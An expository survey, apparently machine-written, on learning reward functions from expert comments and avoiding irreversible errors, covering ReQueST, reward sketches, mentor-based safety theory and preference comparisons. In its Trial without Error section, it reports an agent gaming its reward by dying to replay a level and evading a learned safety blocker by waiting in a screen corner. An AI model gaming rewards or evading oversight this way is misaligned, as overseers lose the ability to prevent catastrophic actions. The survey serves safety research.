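# Learning a Reward Function from an Expert's Comments When the Dynamics and the Unsafe States Are Unknown

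## What does the agent not know, and what can the expert tell it?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their judgements or behaviour, then acts on the result. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. In chess these numbers are easy to supply, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for scoring how well a car is driven through a town, but most drivers can watch a clip and say whether the driving was good.

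Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, studied an agent that does not know how its environment responds to actions, what the expert wants, or which situations are dangerous. It can ask the expert, but every question takes the expert's time. In a post introducing the work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) gave two examples of things such an agent should not learn about by trying them: driving a mobile robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, moved the problem into a three-dimensional game world with real people giving the feedback. Most recently, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and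 Justifications via World Models*, used a racing game and asked people for reasons as well as judgments.

### The setting

The usual formal description is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, treat as an idealised form of learning from interaction. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, it has six parts:

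(S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ)

S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. The dynamics τ give the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property), so a state must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. The distribution μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) scores a single transition, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

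A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following one produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, whose return is

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

When a task has a natural end, such as one play of a game (an episode), people often add up the rewards without discounting them. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaged over the starting states and any randomness in the dynamics.

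The reward is supposed to specify what the designer wants achieved, but not how. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game.

None of the six parts marks a state as unsafe. An unsafe state is one the expert wants the agent never to enter, whether or not the agent can get out again. Designers can include this in R as a penalty or keep it as a separate constraint that the agent must respect whatever the reward. The agent can recover from some unsafe states, as when a car strays onto the grass and can drive back. In one of the worlds that Rahtz and colleagues built, falling off the platform ends the episode. In another, the distance between two red blocks sets the reward signal that an ordinary learner receives, so an agent that bumps into them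 corrupts its own training.

Suppose a robot has to cross a building. A corridor reaches the goal in 2 steps, but it runs beside a ditch that the robot may slip into. A safe detour takes 5 steps. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, and each step subtracts 1.

The robot does not know the dynamics, so it cannot tell how often a step in the corridor ends in the ditch, or even that this can happen. It does not know the starting states, which are the places where people will put it down. It does not know either reward, the 10 or the 1. It also does not know which states are unsafe, so it cannot tell whether the ditch is dangerous.

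The agent's starting states can determine whether it ever learns of a danger. In a navigation task that Reddy and colleagues designed, the agent trains from one corner of a square, close to the goal, and later has to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. It would not ordinarily go near the trap during training.

If the reward function includes the expert's dislike of the ditch, then anyone who knew the whole function would know about the ditch. Listing the unsafe states as a separate unknown is still useful in practice, because they are rare in ordinary data. A reward model, the agent's learned estimate of the expert's reward function, can therefore be accurate almost everywhere and wrong about the ditch.

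### Why trial and error has to find the ditch first

An ordinary reinforcement learner starts without useful estimates of what its actions are worth. It tries an action, observes the next state and the reward, and uses them to update its estimate. The robot receives the penalty for the ditch only when it enters the ditch. Until then, it can't distinguish the ditch from any other place it hasn't visited, and it can't avoid all such places because the goal is one of them.

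An agent can enter unsafe states many times during training. Rahtz and colleagues trained a standard learner on their platform with the true rewards, +1 for each apple eaten and −1 for a fall. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. With harsher penalties of −5 and −10, training failed to converge. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a strong image-based learner on their racing game, also with the true reward. It spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training and still touched the grass afterwards. This is hardly surprising, because the reward was +10 for a new patch of road and −1 for leaving the track, so the agent gained by crossing a little grass to reach one more patch.

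Both learners were given the reward. Replacing the reward with a human judge does not solve the problem by itself either. Leike and Reddy point out that earlier methods asked people to evaluate what the agent had done in its real environment, so the agent had to reach the unsafe state before anyone could object to it. Their method, ReQueST, has the expert judge imagined trajectories instead.

### What the designers already know

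The agent's ignorance is different from that of the people who build it. Leike and Reddy write that their agent has "one source of information", the expert's feedback about unsafe states. This cannot be literally true, because their method begins by training a model of the dynamics on recorded trajectories. Those recordings are also a source of information, and somebody chose how to collect them.

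In ReQueST the expert only sorts each transition into "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", and the designers decide what each label is worth. For the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set good to +1, unsafe to −10 and neutral to 0, so one unsafe transition cancels ten good ones. For a car racing game they chose +10, −1 and 0 so that the car would not drive too timidly, which means one good transition offsets ten unsafe ones. The relative weight of progress and danger is arguably the most important part of a safety-critical objective, and the agent did not learn it from the expert. The designers also wrote the navigation task's dynamics into the program by hand (new position equals old position plus velocity, with some random noise), so that experiment does not test learning under unknown dynamics.

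Instructions to annotators work in the same way, but less visibly. Rahtz and colleagues collected reward sketches, which are curves that a paid contractor draws to show how well the agent is doing at each moment of a video. Although sketching is in principle a very free form of comment, the researchers gave the contractors written rules. The contractors were to sketch 0 with no apple in view, 2.5 with an apple far away, rising to 10 when very close to one, and −10 as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, with nothing between 0 and −10. They were also told that staying away from the edge mattered more than eating apples. The reward model therefore learned largely the researchers' specification from the contractors' sketches. The researchers then programmed a bonus of +100 for eating an apple, because with the sketches alone the best behaviour would have been to walk up to an apple and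 stand there.

Kazantzidis and colleagues show a person two short clips and ask which is better and why. In their harder racing game, the person picks the reason from a fixed menu: hitting another car, driving over a pothole, driving on grass, or a default for everything else. The designers wrote the menu, ranked its entries by severity and gave each a numerical weight. An expert who cared about any other danger would have to choose the default. The finished agent plans by choosing among random action sequences that the designers consider "sensible". It also relies on recordings of 600 games on the plain track, or 800 with obstacles. The researchers played these games themselves, mostly carefully but with some deliberate mistakes.

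The theoretical paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar allowance. It assumes that "the agent begins with no prior knowledge", but the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent also has a measure of how similar two states are, a guarantee that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones, and a class of policies to choose from. It has no knowledge of its particular environment and no earlier recordings. The racing agent, by contrast, has hundreds of recordings but cannot ask anyone for help once it is driving.

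These assumptions are legitimate, and some are probably unavoidable. But "no prior knowledge" always means no knowledge of certain listed kinds, and those kinds may differ considerably between two results that both use the phrase.

### Judging and showing

An expert can inform the agent by commenting on behavior or by demonstrating it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose new owners either demonstrate what they want or comment on what they see it do. A demonstration is a recording of the expert acting. A comment is any evaluation the expert gives, such as a one-word label, a drawn curve, a comparison, a reason or free text. The distinction matters because a demonstration depends on the expert's skill and beliefs about the dynamics as well as the expert's wishes. An expert who takes a detour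 may want to avoid a ditch, or may only think that the direct route is slippery. People can also judge driving that they could not do themselves, whereas an agent that imitates demonstrations is limited by their quality.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) divides feedback more finely. It classes ratings and comparisons as evaluative, demonstrations and corrections as instructional, and judgements about features of situations as descriptive. It notes that any declarative statement about the environment could count as descriptive, but uses the narrower sense. This choice affects what the robot can learn from a comment. "Ending up in the ditch is terrible" is an evaluation and bears on the reward. "The floor beside the ditch is wet" is a claim about the dynamics, which a system that only collects evaluations cannot record. The agent learns how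 good an outcome is from a label or a score, but it has to learn how likely the outcome is from recordings.

Those recordings often show people acting, so they can be mistaken for demonstrations of the task. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors who made the recordings to explore the world as thoroughly as they safely could, and to leave the apples alone some of the time. The agent used the recordings to learn the dynamics and learned the task from the sketches.

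### When a learned objective matches

Asking whether a reward model matches the expert's preferences assumes that those preferences define a single reward function. Metz and colleagues caution in their 2024 survey that such a function may not exist when people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent standards, as in matters of taste. The assumption seems reasonable for physical hazards such as ditches and cliffs.

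Even then, requiring the learned reward function to match the true one number by number is too strict, because doubling every reward in the robot's building leaves the best route unchanged. Skalse and colleagues judge the learned function by its purpose. If the purpose is to compute an optimal policy, any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one will do. They also caution that practical algorithms do not always find the optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the expert's whole ranking of policies. A robot that misses the best route should at least take the one the expert would rank second.

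Matching the expert's best behaviour in this building is still a weak standard for a reward model. Suppose the expert prefers the detour, and the model gives extra reward for arriving that way but no penalty for the ditch. The robot will take the detour, as the expert would want. But if the detour is blocked, nothing in the model keeps the robot away from the ditch.

Reddy and colleagues say they learn a reward function to meet the stronger standard, good behaviour in new environments as well. They want a compact representation of the expert's objectives that carries over to different dynamics or starting states. Their formal problem, however, changes the starting states but keeps the dynamics fixed. Theoretical guarantees are much harder to get when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a broad class of data, including the expert's own behaviour, a reward function can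 fit everything the agent observed and still be essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. The theorem applies when the reward may depend on the state the agent lands in, as it naturally would for a robot that might land in a ditch. It also covers an agent that learns its reward in a slightly inaccurate simulator and is then used in the real world.

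## Could an agent that assumes nothing avoid irreversible errors?

An agent that assumed nothing could not reliably avoid irreversible errors. In an example that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", an agent has to choose between two actions. One leads to a state where it gets a high reward at every later step, and the other leads to a state where it gets a low reward at every later step. The agent can't leave either state once it gets there. It has tried neither action and has no information that distinguishes them.

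Suppose the high reward is 1, the low reward is 0 and the agent acts for T steps in one of two worlds that differ only in where the actions lead. In world A the left action leads to Heaven, and in world B the right action does. The agent sees the same thing in both worlds before its first choice, so any algorithm goes left with the same probability p in both. It therefore lands in Hell with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. In Hell it loses 1 unit of reward on each of the remaining T − 1 steps, so its expected loss is (1 − p)(T − 1) in world A and p(T − 1) in world B. These losses add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Over a million steps, the agent therefore has an expected loss of about 500,000 or more in one of the worlds, and tossing a coin keeps the larger of the two losses as small as possible.

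Researchers call this lost reward regret. They usually want it to grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In the Heaven or Hell example, it grows in proportion to T. A faster computer or more steps would not help, because the agent gets the useful information only after it has chosen.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a variant in which the agent earns 1 per step for as long as it repeats one action, while taking the other action even once sends it to a trap, a state that it cannot leave and where it earns nothing. The agent could do well forever by repeating the safe action, but it doesn't know which action that is. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which predates both papers, contains a "Heaven&Hell" example of the same problem. It also gives a gentler way to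 score the example, which counts the wrong turn as one wrong decision instead of T lost units of reward, but the agent still ends up in Hell.

### Assumptions that remove the problem

Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, which is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery. Sometimes the designers return the agent to a starting state after each episode, and sometimes they assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious version of the assumption is to compare the agent's choices only with the best ones available from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then has a perfect record, since all actions there are equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind on a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

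In a laboratory, a person can reset the environment. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) deals with cases such as a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. The agent can call a supervisor, who puts everything back to a starting state. This fixes errors that the agent could not undo, but it takes the supervisor's time and only works for damage that people can repair.

Designers can instead give the agent knowledge about safety. If they specify exactly which actions are unsafe, it has nothing left to learn about safety. If they give it a safe policy, it can fall back on that policy while it learns the rest, though this usually requires further conditions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two such results, in which the agent starts with a policy that satisfies the safety constraints with room to spare, periodically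 returns to a starting state, and observes the safety cost of its actions. Designers can also supply knowledge in advance as recordings from which a simulator is learned.

The remaining option is to let the agent ask somebody.

### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, studies an agent that acts for T steps without a reset, in a world that may have infinitely many states. Before each action, the agent can ask what a mentor would do. It never observes a reward.

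Plaut and colleagues measure regret as the difference between the mentor's and the agent's expected total rewards when both start from the same state and act separately. If the mentor enters Heaven and the agent enters Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. The mentor need not be optimal, but a mentor who misjudges a danger weakens the guarantee. They want both the regret and the number of requests for help to grow more slowly than T.

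In such a world the agent may never see the same state twice, so a mentor's answer is useless unless it also applies to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that it does *local generalization*. For the dynamics τ and the mentor's policy πᵐ, it requires that

‖τ(s, πᵐ(s)) − τ(s, πᵐ(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

for every pair of states s and s′. The right-hand side is the distance between the two states, multiplied by a constant L. The left-hand side compares two distributions over next states, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event (their total variation distance). In both of these distributions the agent is in state s. In the first it does what the mentor would do in s, and in the second it does what the mentor would do in s′. If the two states are close, copying the mentor's answer from s′ must have almost the same consequences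 as asking again.

Their example is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are otherwise alike, so a doctor's answer about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a poor way to encode the state, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to find out how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state where it has already asked. It does not need to know L or to have the encoding explicitly.

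The condition is strict. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and a mentor steers left of a tree from one spot and right of it from a spot a millimetre away. Both routes are safe, but they lead to different next states with certainty, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. L then has to be enormous, and the regret bound grows in proportion to L.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

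In their proof, Plaut and colleagues build the agent in three steps, which they call reductions because each turns a harder problem into one that an existing algorithm can solve.

The reductions start with an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the correct answer. In the first reduction, the agent sees fewer answers. It asks the mentor at random times, about k times in T steps, and learns only from those answers. Its expected number of wrong predictions is roughly (T/k) · d · log k, where d is the VC dimension of the class of policies the agent considers, a measure of how complicated the mentor's policy might be. For two actions, d is the largest number of states to which those policies can assign actions in every possible combination. The result requires that the class contain the mentor's policy. It also requires either some randomness in the agent's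 next state or a stronger condition on the class.

Wrong predictions do no harm in ordinary online learning, but here one could be fatal. So in the second reduction, the agent takes a predicted action only if it has already asked the mentor in a state within distance ε of the current one and the mentor took that action there. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. A wrong prediction that passes this check can add at most Lε to the probability of an irreversible error, because the mentor chose the same action nearby. Multiplying Lε by the expected number of wrong predictions bounds the total added risk. With suitable values of k and ε, this total goes to zero as T grows. The total has to go to zero, not just the average per step, because one irreversible error ruins the whole attempt.

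The third reduction turns the safety guarantee into a reward guarantee without changing the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. The first measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent visits, and the second measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. A robot that falls into a ditch and then acts as the mentor would there does well on the first part and badly on the second. Local generalization limits how far the agent's distribution over states can drift from the mentor's, and being in the wrong state loses at most 1 unit of reward per step. The regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the total from the second reduction. If that total shrinks toward zero as T grows, the regret grows more slowly than T.

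A mentor and local generalization are not enough on their own. Plaut and colleagues proved in their earlier paper that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor for help falls to zero is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause an irreversible error, even when the mentor could certainly avoid one. They also proved that without local generalization the problem cannot be solved, even when the class of policies is simple.

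### How much slower than time?

The bounds depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of wrong predictions is T/k, or T^(1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by ε gives a total risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)), and multiplying that by T gives a regret of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

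The number of requests for help has the same exponent, because the k random requests outnumber those triggered by unfamiliar states. The table shows this for a million steps, along with how many steps the agent needs before the bound on its requests falls to a tenth of all steps.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Steps until requests fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 32,000 | 10⁴ |
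| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 530,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | about 930,000 | 10²⁰² |

A simple robot arm can need more than ten dimensions to describe the positions and speeds of its joints. At a thousand decisions per second, 10²² steps would take about 300 billion years. These figures also leave out a factor of log T that makes the regret bound larger, by about 14 times for a million steps. If L, d and the hidden constant are all 1, the bound for two dimensions rises to about 1.4 million, which is more than the agent could possibly lose, so the theorem guarantees nothing about regret at this time scale.

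These are upper bounds, so a real agent might do much better, and a good encoding could describe a complicated scene with a few numbers. The bounds are large mostly because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples. Irreversibility does not seem to be the main reason. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent, although it assumes that every error is recoverable. With recordings made in advance, the agent would not have to get every example by asking the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues expect that such recordings could improve the bounds considerably.

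A good encoding is hard to find. The agent must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising without error when a situation is unfamiliar, and nobody knows how to do that in general. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. But they have shown that an agent can, in principle, approach a mentor's performance and gradually stop asking for help in a world with infinitely many states where some errors are irreversible.

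### Other kinds of help

Kosoy obtained better rates for a much smaller problem, with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses about the world. Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who acts in its place. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. This standard is lenient, because an advisor who acts at random meets it in a world without traps.

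Kosoy's agent periodically picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks its remaining hypotheses. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it, and otherwise it delegates. The discount rate γ sets the time horizon, since the agent cares about roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. When that horizon is a million steps, and ignoring all other factors, the regret is about 32,000 and the number of delegations about 32. One of those other factors is the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so the result is much weaker when there are many hypotheses.

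In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner gets a different kind of help. It specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when somebody runs it. For a large class of environments with traps, regret grows as √T and the number of recorded transitions only as log T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that both can become proportional to T in the worst case, since they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. The method also requires somewhere to run the policy without suffering the consequences.

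Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dropped the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Their agent assigns a probability to each of a countable collection of possible worlds and updates these probabilities as it observes. At each step it keeps just enough of the most probable worlds to cover some fraction β of the total probability, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It may defer to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and it always defers when the worst case of every option is zero.

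This pessimism protects against dangers that the designers never thought of. For any event that has not happened yet, such as the robot entering the ditch, one of the possible worlds matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Both worlds predict the same observations before the event, so no observation up to then can favor the real one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the other world under consideration, gives any plan that enters the ditch a worst-case value of zero, and either does something else or defers. Nobody has to tell the agent about ditches, but its collection of possible worlds must include this one.

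Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes a given event for the first time with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true world, and c is its initial probability for the altered world divided by w. If c · w is one in a thousand, 99% safety requires β = 0.99999. The agent can raise w by first watching the mentor act.

In the limit, the agent also does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. But there is no bound on how long this takes, and the computation is intractable for rich collections of worlds. The comparison with the mentor starts from whatever state the agent has reached, so the guarantee that it avoids Hell has to come from the separate safety theorem.

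The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, allows for a large negative reward and hands control to a mentor when the best value it can expect falls too low. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's regret relative to the best of several mentors grows more slowly than time, and that while the agent pursues reward, it does not trigger any given simple event before a mentor has done so. Like its predecessor, the agent must be approximated before a computer can run it.

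*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives a condition under which a learned predictor leads to the same decision about whether to hand over as the ideal predictor. The ideal value must differ from the threshold by more than (L + 1)b + ζ, where b bounds the predictor's error over whole trajectories and ζ is the planning error. The trade-off is that a larger L requires a more accurate predictor. If L is 99 and b is 0.001, then even with perfect planning the condition fails when the ideal value is within 0.1 of the threshold, on a scale where the best possible return is 1.

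### Doing nothing when nobody can help

A mentor may be unavailable, or there may be too many agents for people to supervise. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can only commit or abstain. Committing means following an existing policy that works well in familiar situations, and it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations and is positive in the most familiar one. The agent's actions don't affect which situations arrive, so it cannot get stuck in a trap, but a single loss can be too large to make up.

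Liaw and Plaut first show that recklessness can lead to infinite expected regret. If very unfamiliar situations are so common that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite, there is a reward function for which this happens to any agent that always commits on its first step. Many standard algorithms start by trying every action once.

Caution cannot always protect the agent either. Suppose it faces a million situations, all at a distance of a million from the familiar one, and L is 1. Committing might yield a reward of 1 every time, or −999,999 every time, since the reward could have fallen by 1 for each unit of distance. If the agent never commits, it misses a total reward of a million in the first case. If it commits even once to find out, it loses 999,999 in the second. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here, just as in Heaven or Hell, even though the agent now has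 a safe action.

When the distribution of situations stays fixed as T grows, learning is possible. Liaw and Plaut's agent abstains whenever the distance exceeds the natural logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps. At smaller distances, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until it has good evidence that committing there does harm. It makes errors, but only tolerable ones. Its regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), multiplied by a power of log T, plus the loss from abstaining in distant situations. For two dimensions and a million steps, the first term is about 83 million, even without constants. An agent that always abstained would lose at most a million, so this guarantee also becomes useful only for much larger T.

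### A person who blocks actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which a person spent about four and a half hours watching every frame of an agent learning Atari games, and replaced any action they considered catastrophic with a safe one. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over. In Pong and Space Invaders, where they had chosen simple catastrophes, the agent learned the game without causing one. In Road Runner the death rate fell by a factor of 50, but not to zero. The agent could score more by dying and replaying the first level, and it got past an early version of the Blocker by waiting to be killed in a corner of the screen.

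The human time was the larger problem. In Pong, the overseers needed 0.8 seconds per observation and 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. About one observation in 166 was such an attempt, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempt, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

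### Copying the mentor without learning the reward

The agent that Plaut and colleagues designed never observes a reward, so its behaviour cannot depend on the reward function. Their bound therefore holds simultaneously for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that rewards the robot for lying in the ditch. A mentor who avoids the ditch does badly under that reward function, and the bound guarantees only that the agent will not do much worse than the mentor. The agent has learned how the mentor acts, but the result does not require it to know the mentor's goals.

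This matters when something changes. If somebody covers the ditch with a steel plate, a robot that knew the mentor's objective and could see that the plate was solid would switch from the detour to the corridor. A robot that only copies the mentor has no way to score the two routes, so it can only ask again or keep taking the detour.

Some of the other agents can outdo their mentors. In Cohen and Hutter's example, heads earns 1, tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Their agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, which it can do because it observes the rewards. In Kosoy's theorem, the reward function is the same under every hypothesis, so the agent has nothing to learn about it. Neither agent infers the reward from the mentor's actions.

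The blocked actions in *Trial without Error* are closer to comments, since each block is a judgement that an action was unacceptable, but a block does not show what was wrong with the action. Saunders and colleagues suggested that people could also explain exactly what caused the catastrophe. Each label would then take more work, but the Blocker might be able to learn from fewer of them.

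## How are comments turned into a reward function, and what does each form assume?

ReQueST and its successors choose actions with a planner, which simulates action sequences and picks the one with the highest total predicted reward. The planner needs a number for every simulated step, but the expert usually gives only a word, a curve or a choice between two clips. A formula converts this feedback into numbers. Each formula assumes something about what the expert meant, and most formulas also determine how much danger to accept for a given amount of progress.

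### Labels

Reddy and colleagues train a classifier that estimates how likely the expert is to call a transition good, unsafe or neutral. The predicted reward is

R̂ = P(good) · R_good + P(unsafe) · R_unsafe + P(neutral) · R_neutral

where R_good, R_unsafe and R_neutral are the designers' constants. Suppose a step is either good or unsafe, and the probability that it is unsafe is u. A neutral step earns 0, so the risky step looks better than a neutral one whenever

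u < R_good / (R_good − R_unsafe).

With the navigation task's constants, +1 and −10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. With the racing game's constants, +10 and −1, it is 10/11, or about 91%. Even if the expert gave the same labels in both cases, the agent would be careful in the first and accept a nine-in-ten chance of danger in the second, and more labels would not change this.

The formula also treats uncertainty in the classifier as if the outcome itself were random. The classifier averages the outputs of four neural networks. If two of them give a step probability 1 of being good and the other two give it probability 1 of being unsafe, the average is one half for each. The predicted reward is then −4.5 with the navigation constants and +4.5 with the racing constants, so the formula rewards the racing agent for a step on which the networks completely disagree.

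Every unsafe step also receives the same penalty. Ten steps on the grass receive ten times the penalty of one step off a cliff, unless the simulated agent stays in an unsafe state after the fall. None of the three labels marks an error as irreversible.

Kazantzidis and colleagues kept rewards of +10 and −1 for the label-based methods they compared with their own, and remarked that those methods had no direct mechanism for safety once the agent was driving. But a larger penalty would have been such a mechanism, and it would have taken the annotators no extra time. Some of the reported safety advantage of reasons over labels may therefore come from the choice of reward values.

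### Score curves

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the drawn score curve to teach a robot arm to lift and stack objects. A person moves through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows progress towards the goal. One person can score hundreds of frames a minute this way.

A curve is informative even when nothing decisive happens. In the apple-collecting world of Rahtz and colleagues, the agent ate an apple in only about 10 of the 500 randomly generated clips, so a model trained on labels had about ten examples of success. A curve also rises when the agent approaches an apple.

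The robot annotators largely agreed about which moments in a video were better, but they often drew on different overall scales. Cabi and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the order. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at moment q than at moment t, the loss for that pair is

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1)

which is zero once the model scores q at least 0.1 above t. One annotator may draw a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and another a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and both curves then have the same effect. A second term fixes the top of the scale. The model should give at least 0.9 to any frame that the annotator drew above 0.85, which counts as success, and at most 0.7 to any frame drawn below that.

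This assumes that a person can reliably say which of two moments is better. Cabi and colleagues think this would be hard when the right speed varies or when the motion repeats itself, as in walking. Their scale runs from no progress to success, so it doesn't measure danger. An arm that stacked the blocks but crushed something on the way would still score 1. They handled safety separately by keeping the gripper inside a small box and limiting how far it could rotate.

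Rahtz and colleagues represented danger by extending the curve below zero. Their contractors drew on a scale from −10 to 10, which the researchers converted to −1 to 1, and the model learned to predict the heights directly. This assumes that a given height means the same thing in every video. The instructions asked for this, but distances to apples were hard to judge consistently in blurry simulated clips.

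The model minimises the squared error, so when the drawings for similar frames differ, it learns their average. Suppose a contractor sees many frames taken at about the same distance from the edge, with an apple far away, and draws −10 in a quarter of them and 2.5 in the rest. The model learns a value of about −0.6, which is almost neutral, even though the instructions ruled out anything between −10 and 0.

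A fixed scale also limits how heavily danger can be penalized. On the converted scale, the penalty for a step too close to the edge is 1, while the researchers programmed a bonus of 100 for eating an apple. The planner looks 100 steps ahead and discounts each step by 0.99, so a plan that spends all of them too close to the edge loses only about 63. An apple eaten within the first 45 steps adds more than that. The bonus therefore reversed the priorities in the researchers' own instructions. The penalty could still keep the agent away from the edge when no apple was at stake, which may be why the agent seldom fell.

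### Comparisons

With comparisons, the expert doesn't need a scale. They watch two clips and say which is better, and a statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, connects their choices to rewards. Let G₁ and G₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Then

P(the expert prefers clip 1) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂))).

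If the totals are equal, the expert is as likely to choose one clip as the other. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one comparison is

−m · ln P − (1 − m) · ln(1 − P)

where m is 1 if the expert preferred clip 1, 0 if they preferred clip 2, and 0.5 if they were indifferent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the sum of these losses small.

The formula depends only on the gap G₁ − G₂. If both clips have k steps, adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises both totals by kc and leaves the gap unchanged, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the constant. This is harmless as long as the planner also compares plans of equal length, but it matters when the length depends on what the agent does. In the robot's building, ignoring the ditch, the corridor earns 10 − 2 = 8 and the detour earns 10 − 5 = 5. Adding 2 to the reward of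 every step fits all the equal-length comparisons just as well, but the corridor then earns 12 and the detour 15, so the robot prefers the longer route.

Comparisons show which clip is better but not whether either is acceptable. The expert's answer takes the same form whether the clips show a scratch and a crash or a good route and an adequate one.

Only the expert's inconsistency shows how large a preference is. If they choose clip 1 in nine out of ten similar cases, the best-fitting reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they always choose it, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. An expert who always makes the same choice between a road and a cliff, and between a fast car and a slow one, gives equally strong evidence in both cases, so the formula can't recover the fact that the cliff matters far more.

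Used in this way, Bradley and Terry's model also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up what happens in it. In the racing game with obstacles, Kazantzidis and colleagues noticed that people disfavoured clips in which the car was approaching an obstacle but had not yet hit it. These judgements are sensible, but they concern what will happen after the clip ends, so they depend on what the expert believes about the dynamics.

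### Adding reasons to comparisons

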